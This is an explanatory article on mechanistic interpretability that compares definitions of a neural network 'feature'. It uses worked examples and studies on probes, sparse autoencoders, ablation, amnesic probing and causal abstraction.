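# Defining neural network features by their causal and computational role

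## What a network computes and what might count as a feature

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in the field look for features, which are candidate units of the network's internal processing that they can pick out, describe and study individually. Many of their findings are claims about features, for instance that one responds to the colour blue or that another makes a chatbot refuse a request. But the field has never agreed on what counts as a feature. Under some definitions, a feature must be something the network's later computation uses, while looser definitions include anything a researcher can reliably find in the network's internal state.

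### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant vector $b$, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result:

$$a = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

A popular choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed from one input to the next. The vector $a$ is the layer's activation on a given input, so it varies with the input. Each of its entries corresponds to one neuron.

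If a layer has $d$ neurons, its activations are points in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length one, and the dot product $v \cdot a$ measures how far an activation $a$ extends along it. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with a one in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere, but most directions combine many neurons.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

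$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term comes from several attention heads running in parallel. Each head computes weights over the token positions, takes a weighted sum of the stream vectors there, and adds a transformed version of that sum at the current position, which moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to produce a wider hidden layer, applies $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

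The stream's value at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything that heads and MLPs have added since. An early part of the network can therefore affect the logits directly through what it adds to this sum, or indirectly by changing what later parts compute.

In the hidden layer of an MLP, $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in the activation space. No operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in the same way, so there is little reason to start with single coordinates when looking for features there, and directions are the natural candidates.

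### More features than neurons

Even in MLP layers, a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. A $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but when $d$ is large, it can contain far more that are nearly perpendicular.

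Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate the principle. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If an activation consists of direction A alone, its dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without error when only one is present at a time. If A and B are present together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. Packing features this way works best when few are present at once.

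Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are only weak evidence for it. Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablations

A probe is a small predictor, often linear, that researchers train separately from the network. They collect a layer's activations on labelled inputs, such as sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If it predicts well on new inputs, the labelled property is decodable from that layer.

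A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It turns each activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary $D$. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having much in $z$ at all. If superposition is roughly right, the dictionary should recover the directions that the network has packed together.

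Ablation works on the running network. Researchers remove the contribution of some part by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input, then let the rest of the computation proceed and compare outputs. For a part $S$, an input $x$ and some score $M$ computed from the output, the effect is

$$s(S, x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}).$$

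Neither the probe's training nor the autoencoder's standard objective takes into account what later layers do with the activation. For example, an MLP neuron might be active exactly when the word "blue" appears but have outgoing weights that are all zero. A probe would readily find it, and an autoencoder trained on that hidden layer would very likely give it a dictionary entry, because omitting it would worsen the reconstruction. Yet ablating the neuron would not change the output.

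### Competing definitions

Whether the disconnected "blue" neuron is a feature depends on whom one asks. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list the objects that interpretability researchers have meant by the word:

- individual neurons, the usage of much early work
- linear directions along which activations vary systematically with some property of interest
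- dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder, which they call the dominant current usage
- nodes of a circuit, that is, of a subnetwork that causally contributes to some behaviour

According to Joshi and colleagues, all of these usages refer to internal units on which one can intervene. This condition is weak, since even the disconnected neuron meets it, although intervening on that neuron has no effect. Only the circuit usage requires a feature to make a causal contribution. Joshi and colleagues don't require this in their own definition. They define a feature as any subspace of a representation space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin) and leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace means anything. Under this definition, the disconnected neuron and even a random direction count as features.

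Two other recent definitions require a feature to have a meaning but don't require the network to use it, so the "blue" neuron qualifies under both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which is about how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes. It describes each feature with a vector for the direction that encodes the pattern and a scalar for how strongly the pattern is present in a given input.

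In this last usage, "feature" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. To avoid this confusion, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the standard philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. Whether the network uses a feature is a question about vehicles, because a later layer can depend on an activation but not on the object it represents. The paper also treats a representation as an internal component that has the function of carrying information about something outside the system and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. If features are representations in this sense, they must by definition have a use in the network, and the "blue"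 neuron does not qualify.

Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept $c$ as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" $c$. A probe can establish that the activation is predictive. If it is also causally relevant, they expect that turning the feature up or down will change behaviour connected with the concept.

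This definition is stricter, though the survey does not apply it consistently. Elsewhere it describes autoencoders as extracting thousands of features, many of which "may be non-causal or illusory", although the definition requires a feature to be causal. The inconsistency is understandable, since researchers commonly use "feature" for whatever their tools extract. The definition also requires a feature to match a concept, which makes it hard to confirm that a quantity is a feature if the network plainly uses it but nobody has thought of a matching concept. Such a quantity could still qualify in principle, because the survey allows concepts without a human description, provided that they are distinct and recur across contexts.

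"Feature" has another meaning outside interpretability. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small networks learn, observes that interpretability's definitions generally lack precise mathematical form. It contrasts them with deep learning theory, where feature learning means that a function called the neural tangent kernel changes during training. The kernel measures how similarly a network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in its weights. This definition is exact, but it doesn't give researchers a list of units to examine.

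### What "used" leaves open

To decide whether a feature must be something the network uses, we first need to define "used". One workable definition is that a quantity is used downstream if changing it, under a stated kind of intervention and on stated inputs, changes later computation and finally the output. Whether a quantity counts as used then depends almost entirely on which intervention and inputs are chosen. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) puts this dependence on measurement ahead of all its other principles, with good reason, since even in small examples a different choice can reverse the answer.

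The measured effect of a part of the network depends on how one intervenes on it. Take a network whose output is $u + c$, where $u$ varies with the input and $c$ is always 5. Setting $c$ to zero lowers the output by 5 on every input, but replacing $c$ with its average, or with its value on another input, changes nothing. The output depends on $c$, but $c$ carries no information about the input. Setting $c$ to zero reveals that dependence, while the other two replacements detect only the effects of variation across inputs. One also has to choose whether to change a whole layer, one direction or some weights, whether to change a part alone or together with others, and how large a change to make. Pushing an activation far outside its normal range along some direction can change the output even when normal variation along that direction does not.

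A part's effect can depend on the input. For example, a part that handles French grammar may do nothing on English text. Averaging over inputs can also hide effects. If ablating a part raises the score by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though ablating it changes the score on every input. Barez and colleagues define both an average effect and coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect is large in either direction. If a change of 1 counts as large, coverage in this example is 100%.

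The size of a part's effect can depend on whether researchers measure logits or probabilities. Suppose a part adds 2 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Ablating it changes all the logits but none of the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Researchers must also choose between measuring the direct effect, along the path to the output that passes through no later part, and the total effect, which includes how all later parts respond.

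In a network with few weights that are exactly zero, changing almost anything changes the output a little. If any change in the output counted, almost everything in the network would count as "used", so researchers set a threshold for how large the change must be. The coverage measure includes one, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state these choices in the claim itself, by naming the exact quantity they want to measure and the class of interventions that defines it. Their example is refusal in chatbots. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations leads to more refusals, that supports the claim that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that researchers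 have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals).

Even a well-specified effect shows only that a part matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from the part's causal role, the operation it performs, because the same drop in performance can fit several accounts of what the part was doing. To tell these accounts apart, they advise stating the operation in advance and predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

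Definitions by use differ in how much of this they are meant to capture. The one with the strictest requirements for a feature's role starts from a simple algorithm proposed as a description of the network. A feature is then whatever part of the activations plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. Researchers test the match with interchange interventions, which give that part the value it takes on another input. A second family of definitions doesn't require a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for directions in activation space that later layers respond to, and they ignore a direction that nothing downstream is sensitive to, even if it varies a great deal. A third family locates the units in the weights, on the grounds that the weights carry out the computation and activations are its results. Researchers split the weights into parameter components and ask which of them the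 output needs on a given input.

None of these definitions would count the disconnected "blue" neuron as a feature. They are much more likely to differ on two parts that do the same job, where removing either one alone changes nothing, or on a part that matters only on inputs nobody has tried. If Williams and colleagues are right to doubt that a network has one true decomposition, some of these differences may be permanent, with different units serving different explanatory purposes.

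## Information that can be read out but is not used

The disconnected "blue" neuron is artificial, but there is a general argument that trained networks hold a good deal of information they never use:

1. With the weights fixed, a layer's activation is a function of the input and of nothing else.
2. Activations therefore inherit structure from the data. A regularity in the inputs reappears in the activations unless some layer happens to destroy it.
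3. Real data contain an enormous number of regularities, and a network with finite capacity can exploit only some of them.
4. A pattern that a researcher finds by studying activations alone may therefore belong to the data and play no part in the network's computation.

Activations inherit structure even when nobody has trained the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show this for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose each input has the form $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of numbers of which only a few are large, the columns of $D$ are directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Then for any weight matrix $W$, including a random one,

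$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The result is again a sum of a few directions plus noise, with the same $z$ as before.

The argument shows only that a pattern *may* be a property of the data, not how often this happens. A network could in principle use nearly everything its activations contain.

People who accept the argument distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are the units that describe the activations' statistics most compactly, for instance in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the units that give the simplest description of the network's computation. One way to measure this simplicity is to draw the network as a causal graph, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature is used to compute another, and choose the features that leave the fewest arrows. Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer is a way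 to find features of the activations, which may or may not also be features of the model.

### A curve the network ignores

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has learned to output $x + 2y$. Every pair in its training data happens to lie on a complicated curve, such as a wavy loop around the origin. The network has learned nothing about the loop, and it still outputs $x + 2y$ for a pair far from it.

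If a hidden layer only rotates the plane, its activations form a rotated loop. A sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary could cover this loop with short segments, each with an entry that is active only on that segment. A researcher might label the entries ("the dent at the upper left") and take them for the network's concepts. Fully describing these activations would require including every wave in the loop, even though a one-line formula fully describes the network.

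Looking at more than one layer doesn't necessarily help. A transcoder, a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input, could predict the rotated segments from the unrotated ones very accurately, but its entries would still be pieces of the loop.

The mismatch can be subtler if the network does use the curve. For example, an autoencoder might divide a curve in a ten-dimensional space into 500 segments, while later layers respond to 100 directions that track most of the curve coarsely and one important stretch very finely. Most of the autoencoder's 500 entries would then match none of the 100 directions, and the important stretch can't be identified from the activations alone.

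### Colours and shapes

Suppose a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. The natural description has four features (blue, red, square and circle), and each object has exactly two of them.

A sparse autoencoder with four entries will tend to learn one entry for each combination of colour and shape, rather than one for each colour and each shape. Suppose the two colours and two shapes have perpendicular directions of length one, so that the activation for a blue square is $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. With separate entries for colour and shape, rebuilding this vector takes two active entries at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is 2. A single "blue square" entry pointing along $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same vector at strength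 $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, so the smaller penalty gives the combined one a lower training loss.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If $k$ colours and $k$ shapes were present at once, and each pair had its own active entry, the combined dictionary would need $k^2$ active entries and the separate one $2k$. For $k = 3$ that is nine against six. But a network might still use combined features in that case, because they suit some later computation. The sparsest description depends on what tends to occur together in the data, while the network's description depends on what later layers do with the activations. (Leftovers of a computation cause related trouble, as when ten neurons jointly approximate $x^2$ and nothing later uses the other nine directions.)

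*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the colour-and-shape case. A toy network had to compress four input features, $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, into a two-dimensional hidden layer and reproduce them at the output. Each input contained one $x$ and one $y$. The network represented $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions along one axis of the hidden layer, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, autoencoders trained on the hidden layer mostly learned directions between the axes, which represent pairs such as "$x_2$ and $y_1$". At one setting, only one of five training runs found even a single original feature. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned pairs even more cleanly.

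Commenters objected that the autoencoders had not failed. With equal strengths, all the data lie on the diagonals, so the pairs are the better description. More generally, a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the autoencoder's training data don't show which pair the experimenters had in mind. One of the experimenters conceded the point for the equal-strength data. The objection is sound, but it also supports looking beyond the activations. The original axes are special in this network because the output layer has to recover the four numbers individually, and the autoencoder has no access to that layer.

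### What a network needs and what a probe can find

The older experiments on this question used probes on language models that are now small and dated, but their designs are still the clearest. Their first finding was that a probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored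 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points.

The control also affected comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise from that layer.

A weakness of control tasks is that a high control score is taken to reflect only what the probe has learned, when the activations also contribute because they contain the identity of the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Researchers still use such controls but now design them around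 the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperformed it.

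A probe's selectivity does not show whether the network uses the property, however. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using training data in which a given property could not help. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. They trained a second network on an equally large random sample and probed both for tense, using separate sentences in which it did vary. For one recurrent architecture, the probe scored 82.79% on the network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.93% on the one trained on the random sample, with chance at 50%. Results for the grammatical number of subjects and objects were similar.

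Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%. This was still above chance, and it was about the same whether or not tense could have helped with the networks' task.

They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c, where only the first letter mattered and c appeared in half the strings at random. A probe could tell whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Shrinking the network's hidden layer made c harder to detect but didn't change performance on the task, as one would expect if limited capacity stops networks from carrying everything in their input.

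These experiments show that a network can encode a property it doesn't need, but not that changing the encoded tense would leave the output unchanged. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether removing an encoded property changes the output of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to delete the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting so many directions could itself do damage, so for comparison they also deleted the same number at random. Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

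| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
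| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, against a baseline of about 59%, but deleting this information did not reduce the model's accuracy and even raised it very slightly. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered the model's accuracy by about 32 points, far more than deleting random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the deletion left so little of the activation that deleting random directions was almost as destructive.

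Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with the damage. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show that a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can find.

The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer, in a test where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deleting information about where phrases end lowered performance by about 1.5 points, and deleting it from some middle layers lowered performance more. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still encode them in the last layer without using them there. Elazar and colleagues also warn that their method misses information that a linear probe can't find, and removes anything that happens to correlate with the information it targets.

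### Probes and interventions since 2025

More recent studies have found the same gap in other networks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned to process nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested a position was and how far apart brackets were, but ablating the corresponding directions had almost no effect on performance. Blocking only the attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. These networks had two layers with one attention head each, so the result may not carry over to large models.

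In larger models, probe accuracy is often a poor guide to where a property is used. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, distinguished two tasks with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, which was easy because the tasks used different vocabulary. Interventions had an effect only in a limited region around layer 5. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared probing with steering (pushing activations along a chosen direction) in multimodal models. Probes worked best where the information had fully built up, while steering usually worked best at an earlier stage, before the model had settled on a token.

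Even when a model uses some of the information behind a probe's prediction, the probe may give the most weight to parts that matter little to the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took an existing probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked autoencoder features by their alignment with the probe and by their importance to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating an equally large set that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe changed 6% and mainly affected the probe's predictions, while ablating a random set changed 1%.

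A probe may give weight to an entry of an activation only to cancel the effect of another feature. Suppose an activation has two entries and mixes two quantities, $a = f_1(1, 0) + f_2(0.6, 0.8)$. The second entry depends only on $f_2$. But a probe needs the weights $(1, -0.75)$ to predict $f_1$ exactly, because it uses the second entry to cancel the contribution of $f_2$ to the first. Someone who looked at the weights might conclude that the second entry represents $f_1$.

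Probes can also underestimate what a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions where objects appeared, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that information is unused, because the probe may be unable to read the form in which the network encodes it.

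*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a correct answer as "present but not used" when a model gives a wrong one. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of such cases, 37 times the chance rate. "Not used" goes too far, because the information may well have raised the right answer's logit while something else raised another logit more. Unlike a probe, an ablation could show whether the information had this effect or none.

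Interventions can also mislead. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) studied language models whose answers did not reflect syntactic information that probes could recover. Steering along the probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing the whole activation with one from another sentence had an effect at particular layers. The model may use syntactic information that lies outside the direction the probe found, or the effect may come from something other than syntax, since replacing a whole activation changes everything in it.

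*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a failed intervention may mean little. The study tested whether decodable information about a model's final answer controls that answer. Before the main test, it tried steering at the point where the model states its answer, where the method should work if it works anywhere. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the paper treats its steering results as uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion. It adds that a successful swap is also hard to interpret, because the full activation just before a word must contain whatever later layers need to produce that word.

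### Autoencoders on random networks

Most of these studies start with a property that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead generate candidate features, which researchers often judge by whether a language model can explain them. If the argument about inherited structure is right, many candidates could pass this test without reflecting anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues checked this by training autoencoders on language models with random rather than learned weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in three variants. In two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained word embeddings or randomising those too. The third was the model as it was before training. As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's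 embedding, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

For 100 dictionary entries sampled from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of when each entry was active, then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored higher. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

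The entries did differ between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, entries became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if these layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An entry for a single word is easy to explain and scores well, even if the network has learned nothing about the word.

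Heap and colleagues argue that good average scores can't show that autoencoders find anything beyond this in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. Their result also isn't quite a case of unused information, because a random network still turns its activations into outputs. Ablating an entry would usually change the output, so the entry counts as used if the only test is whether changing it changes the output. To exclude such entries, a definition has to say what the computation is for, or at least require that training shaped it.

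### Whether the network's own units matter

One response is to keep decomposing activations and then intervene on the resulting candidate features to identify which ones the network uses. If steering or ablating a candidate changes the output in the expected way, the network uses it. Researchers already do this routinely, and a reliable test would also let them compare and improve methods for finding features.

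Critics reply that such tests give some evidence but are too easy to pass. It is often unclear what the output *should* be after an intervention, and a direction that resembles the right one has much the same effect. If its cosine similarity with the right direction is 0.9, projecting it out removes 81% of the quantity the network uses. In the colour-and-shape example, ablating "blue square" changes both the colour and the shape that later layers receive, so the combined entry passes. Even the loop that the network does not use could pass, because an entry for one segment carries the values of $x$ and $y$ there, and deleting it changes $x + 2y$. Showing that the loop itself is irrelevant requires a more deliberate intervention, such as moving the activation off the loop and checking that the output still follows the formula.

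Other defenders of autoencoders doubt that the exact units matter. In the example, "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so adding their effects gives the effect of redness. On this view, a network has no human concepts, and researchers have to translate its activity into terms people can understand. A translation that divides the activity differently may be less convenient without being false.

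The critics answer that the same defence would work for individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, which autoencoders never quite do, and every other direction is some combination of them. The critics say an autoencoder's whole purpose is to piece together the right features, so nobody would need one if it were enough that this could be done afterwards from the later computation. This is a good reply to the claim that any faithful description will do, but the defenders were asking for one that people can also read, and a list of neuron values isn't readable. They would gladly give up the network's exact units for a complete and readable list of what it represents, though several of them doubt that current autoencoders provide one.

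Readability also matters for safety. The weights of a classifier that separates A from B are little help in judging whether it is safe unless one knows what A and B are. Identifying A and B takes information about the data, which features of the activations capture well. Critics accept that a partial understanding might be enough to monitor a model, but warn that a monitor built on a direction with no clean causal link to the computation could mislead the people relying on it.

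## Features as variables in a higher-level algorithm

Causal abstraction addresses the complaint that nobody knows what the output should be after an intervention. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, change one of its variables and note the new output. They then make the matching change in the network's activations. If the two outputs agree for every such change, the part of the activations they changed plays the role of that variable and counts as a feature.

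A task called hierarchical equality is the standard example. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair:

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

A bracket is True when the statement inside it holds. A network could produce the same outputs in other ways, such as by memorising the answer to every possible input, so we can't tell from its outputs alone whether anything inside it corresponds to $Y_1$.

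### Causal models and alignments

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes both networks and algorithms as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. The algorithm above is a causal model with seven variables. A network is a much larger one, with a variable for each neuron and mechanisms made of weights and ReLUs. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the input and the mechanisms determine every value. $\mathrm{Solve}(M)$ stands for the resulting state of model $M$.

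A hard intervention $i$ fixes some variables at chosen values by replacing their mechanisms with constants. The result is a new model $M_i$ in which all other mechanisms are unchanged. Feeding a network an input is a hard intervention on the input neurons.

An alignment connects a low-level model $L$ (the network) to a high-level model $H$ (the algorithm). It has two parts:

1. A partition of the low-level variables. Each high-level variable $X$ gets its own cell $\Pi_X$, a non-empty group of neurons that overlaps with no other cell. One further cell, $\Pi_\bot$, takes the neurons that correspond to no high-level variable.
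2. A map $\pi_X$ for each high-level variable, which turns the activations of its cell into a value of $X$. The map may be undefined for some activations.

Together, the maps translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm (call this translation $\tau$) and an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm (call this $\omega$). $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ under the alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

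$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, researchers intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result.

Researchers usually build the maps for intermediate variables from data rather than by hand, running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing each cell's activations with the value of its variable. This fails if two inputs produce the same activations in the cell but different values of the variable. The variable must therefore be decodable from its cell, at least by a lookup table, before researchers can test whether the network uses it. Maps built this way also cover only activations that occur on real inputs, so the only interventions that can be tested are interchange interventions, which give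 a cell the value it takes on another input.

Under this definition, a feature is a part of the activations that can stand in for a high-level variable under every aligned intervention. Neurons in the leftover cell aren't features relative to that algorithm, but in a layered network, many of them carry out the steps that lead from one high-level variable to the next.

### Three ways to simplify a network

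Every alignment is a sequence of three operations. Marginalisation drops the leftover neurons and connects whatever fed into them directly to whatever they fed into. A variable merge then turns each remaining cell into a single variable whose value is a list of activations. Finally, a value merge treats different lists as the same value. For example, many patterns of activity could all become "the shapes differ".

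An alignment can always simplify a network this way, but the result need not behave like the network under interventions. An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows this, though not by design. A network outputs the larger of two positive numbers by adding up three hidden neurons and halving the sum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\right]$$

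Geiger and colleagues marginalise the third neuron, merge the first two, and then merge their values until the only information left is whether $x_1 \ge x_2$. The simplified algorithm checks which number is larger and outputs that one. They present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it doesn't meet their definition. If the network runs on (1, 3) with its first two neurons set to 10 and 0, the values they take on (11, 1), it outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 0 + 4) = 7$. If the algorithm runs on (1, 3) with its variable set to indicate that the first number is larger, it outputs 1.

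The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, which the value merge discarded. If the variable is $|x_1 - x_2|$ instead, the algorithm becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(|x_1 - x_2| + x_1 + x_2)$, which also gives 7 here and agrees with the network after every interchange. Both algorithms are right on all ordinary inputs, so only the intervention shows that the network uses the difference rather than a yes-or-no comparison.

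### One interchange in full

For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which the cells are easy to see. Each shape has a code of two numbers. Four hidden neurons hold the positive and negative parts of the difference between the first two codes, so all four are zero exactly when the first pair matches. Four more neurons do the same for the second pair. These two groups are the cells for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. If the activations in the first group add up to $p$ and those in the second to $q$, later layers compute the score

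$$|p - q| - (1 - \varepsilon)(p + q)$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The score is positive if exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is zero, which is when the answer should be False, and it is zero or negative otherwise.

Suppose the code for a triangle is (1, 0), the code for a square is (0, 1), and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so $p = 0$ and $q = 2$. The score is $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$, and the output is False.

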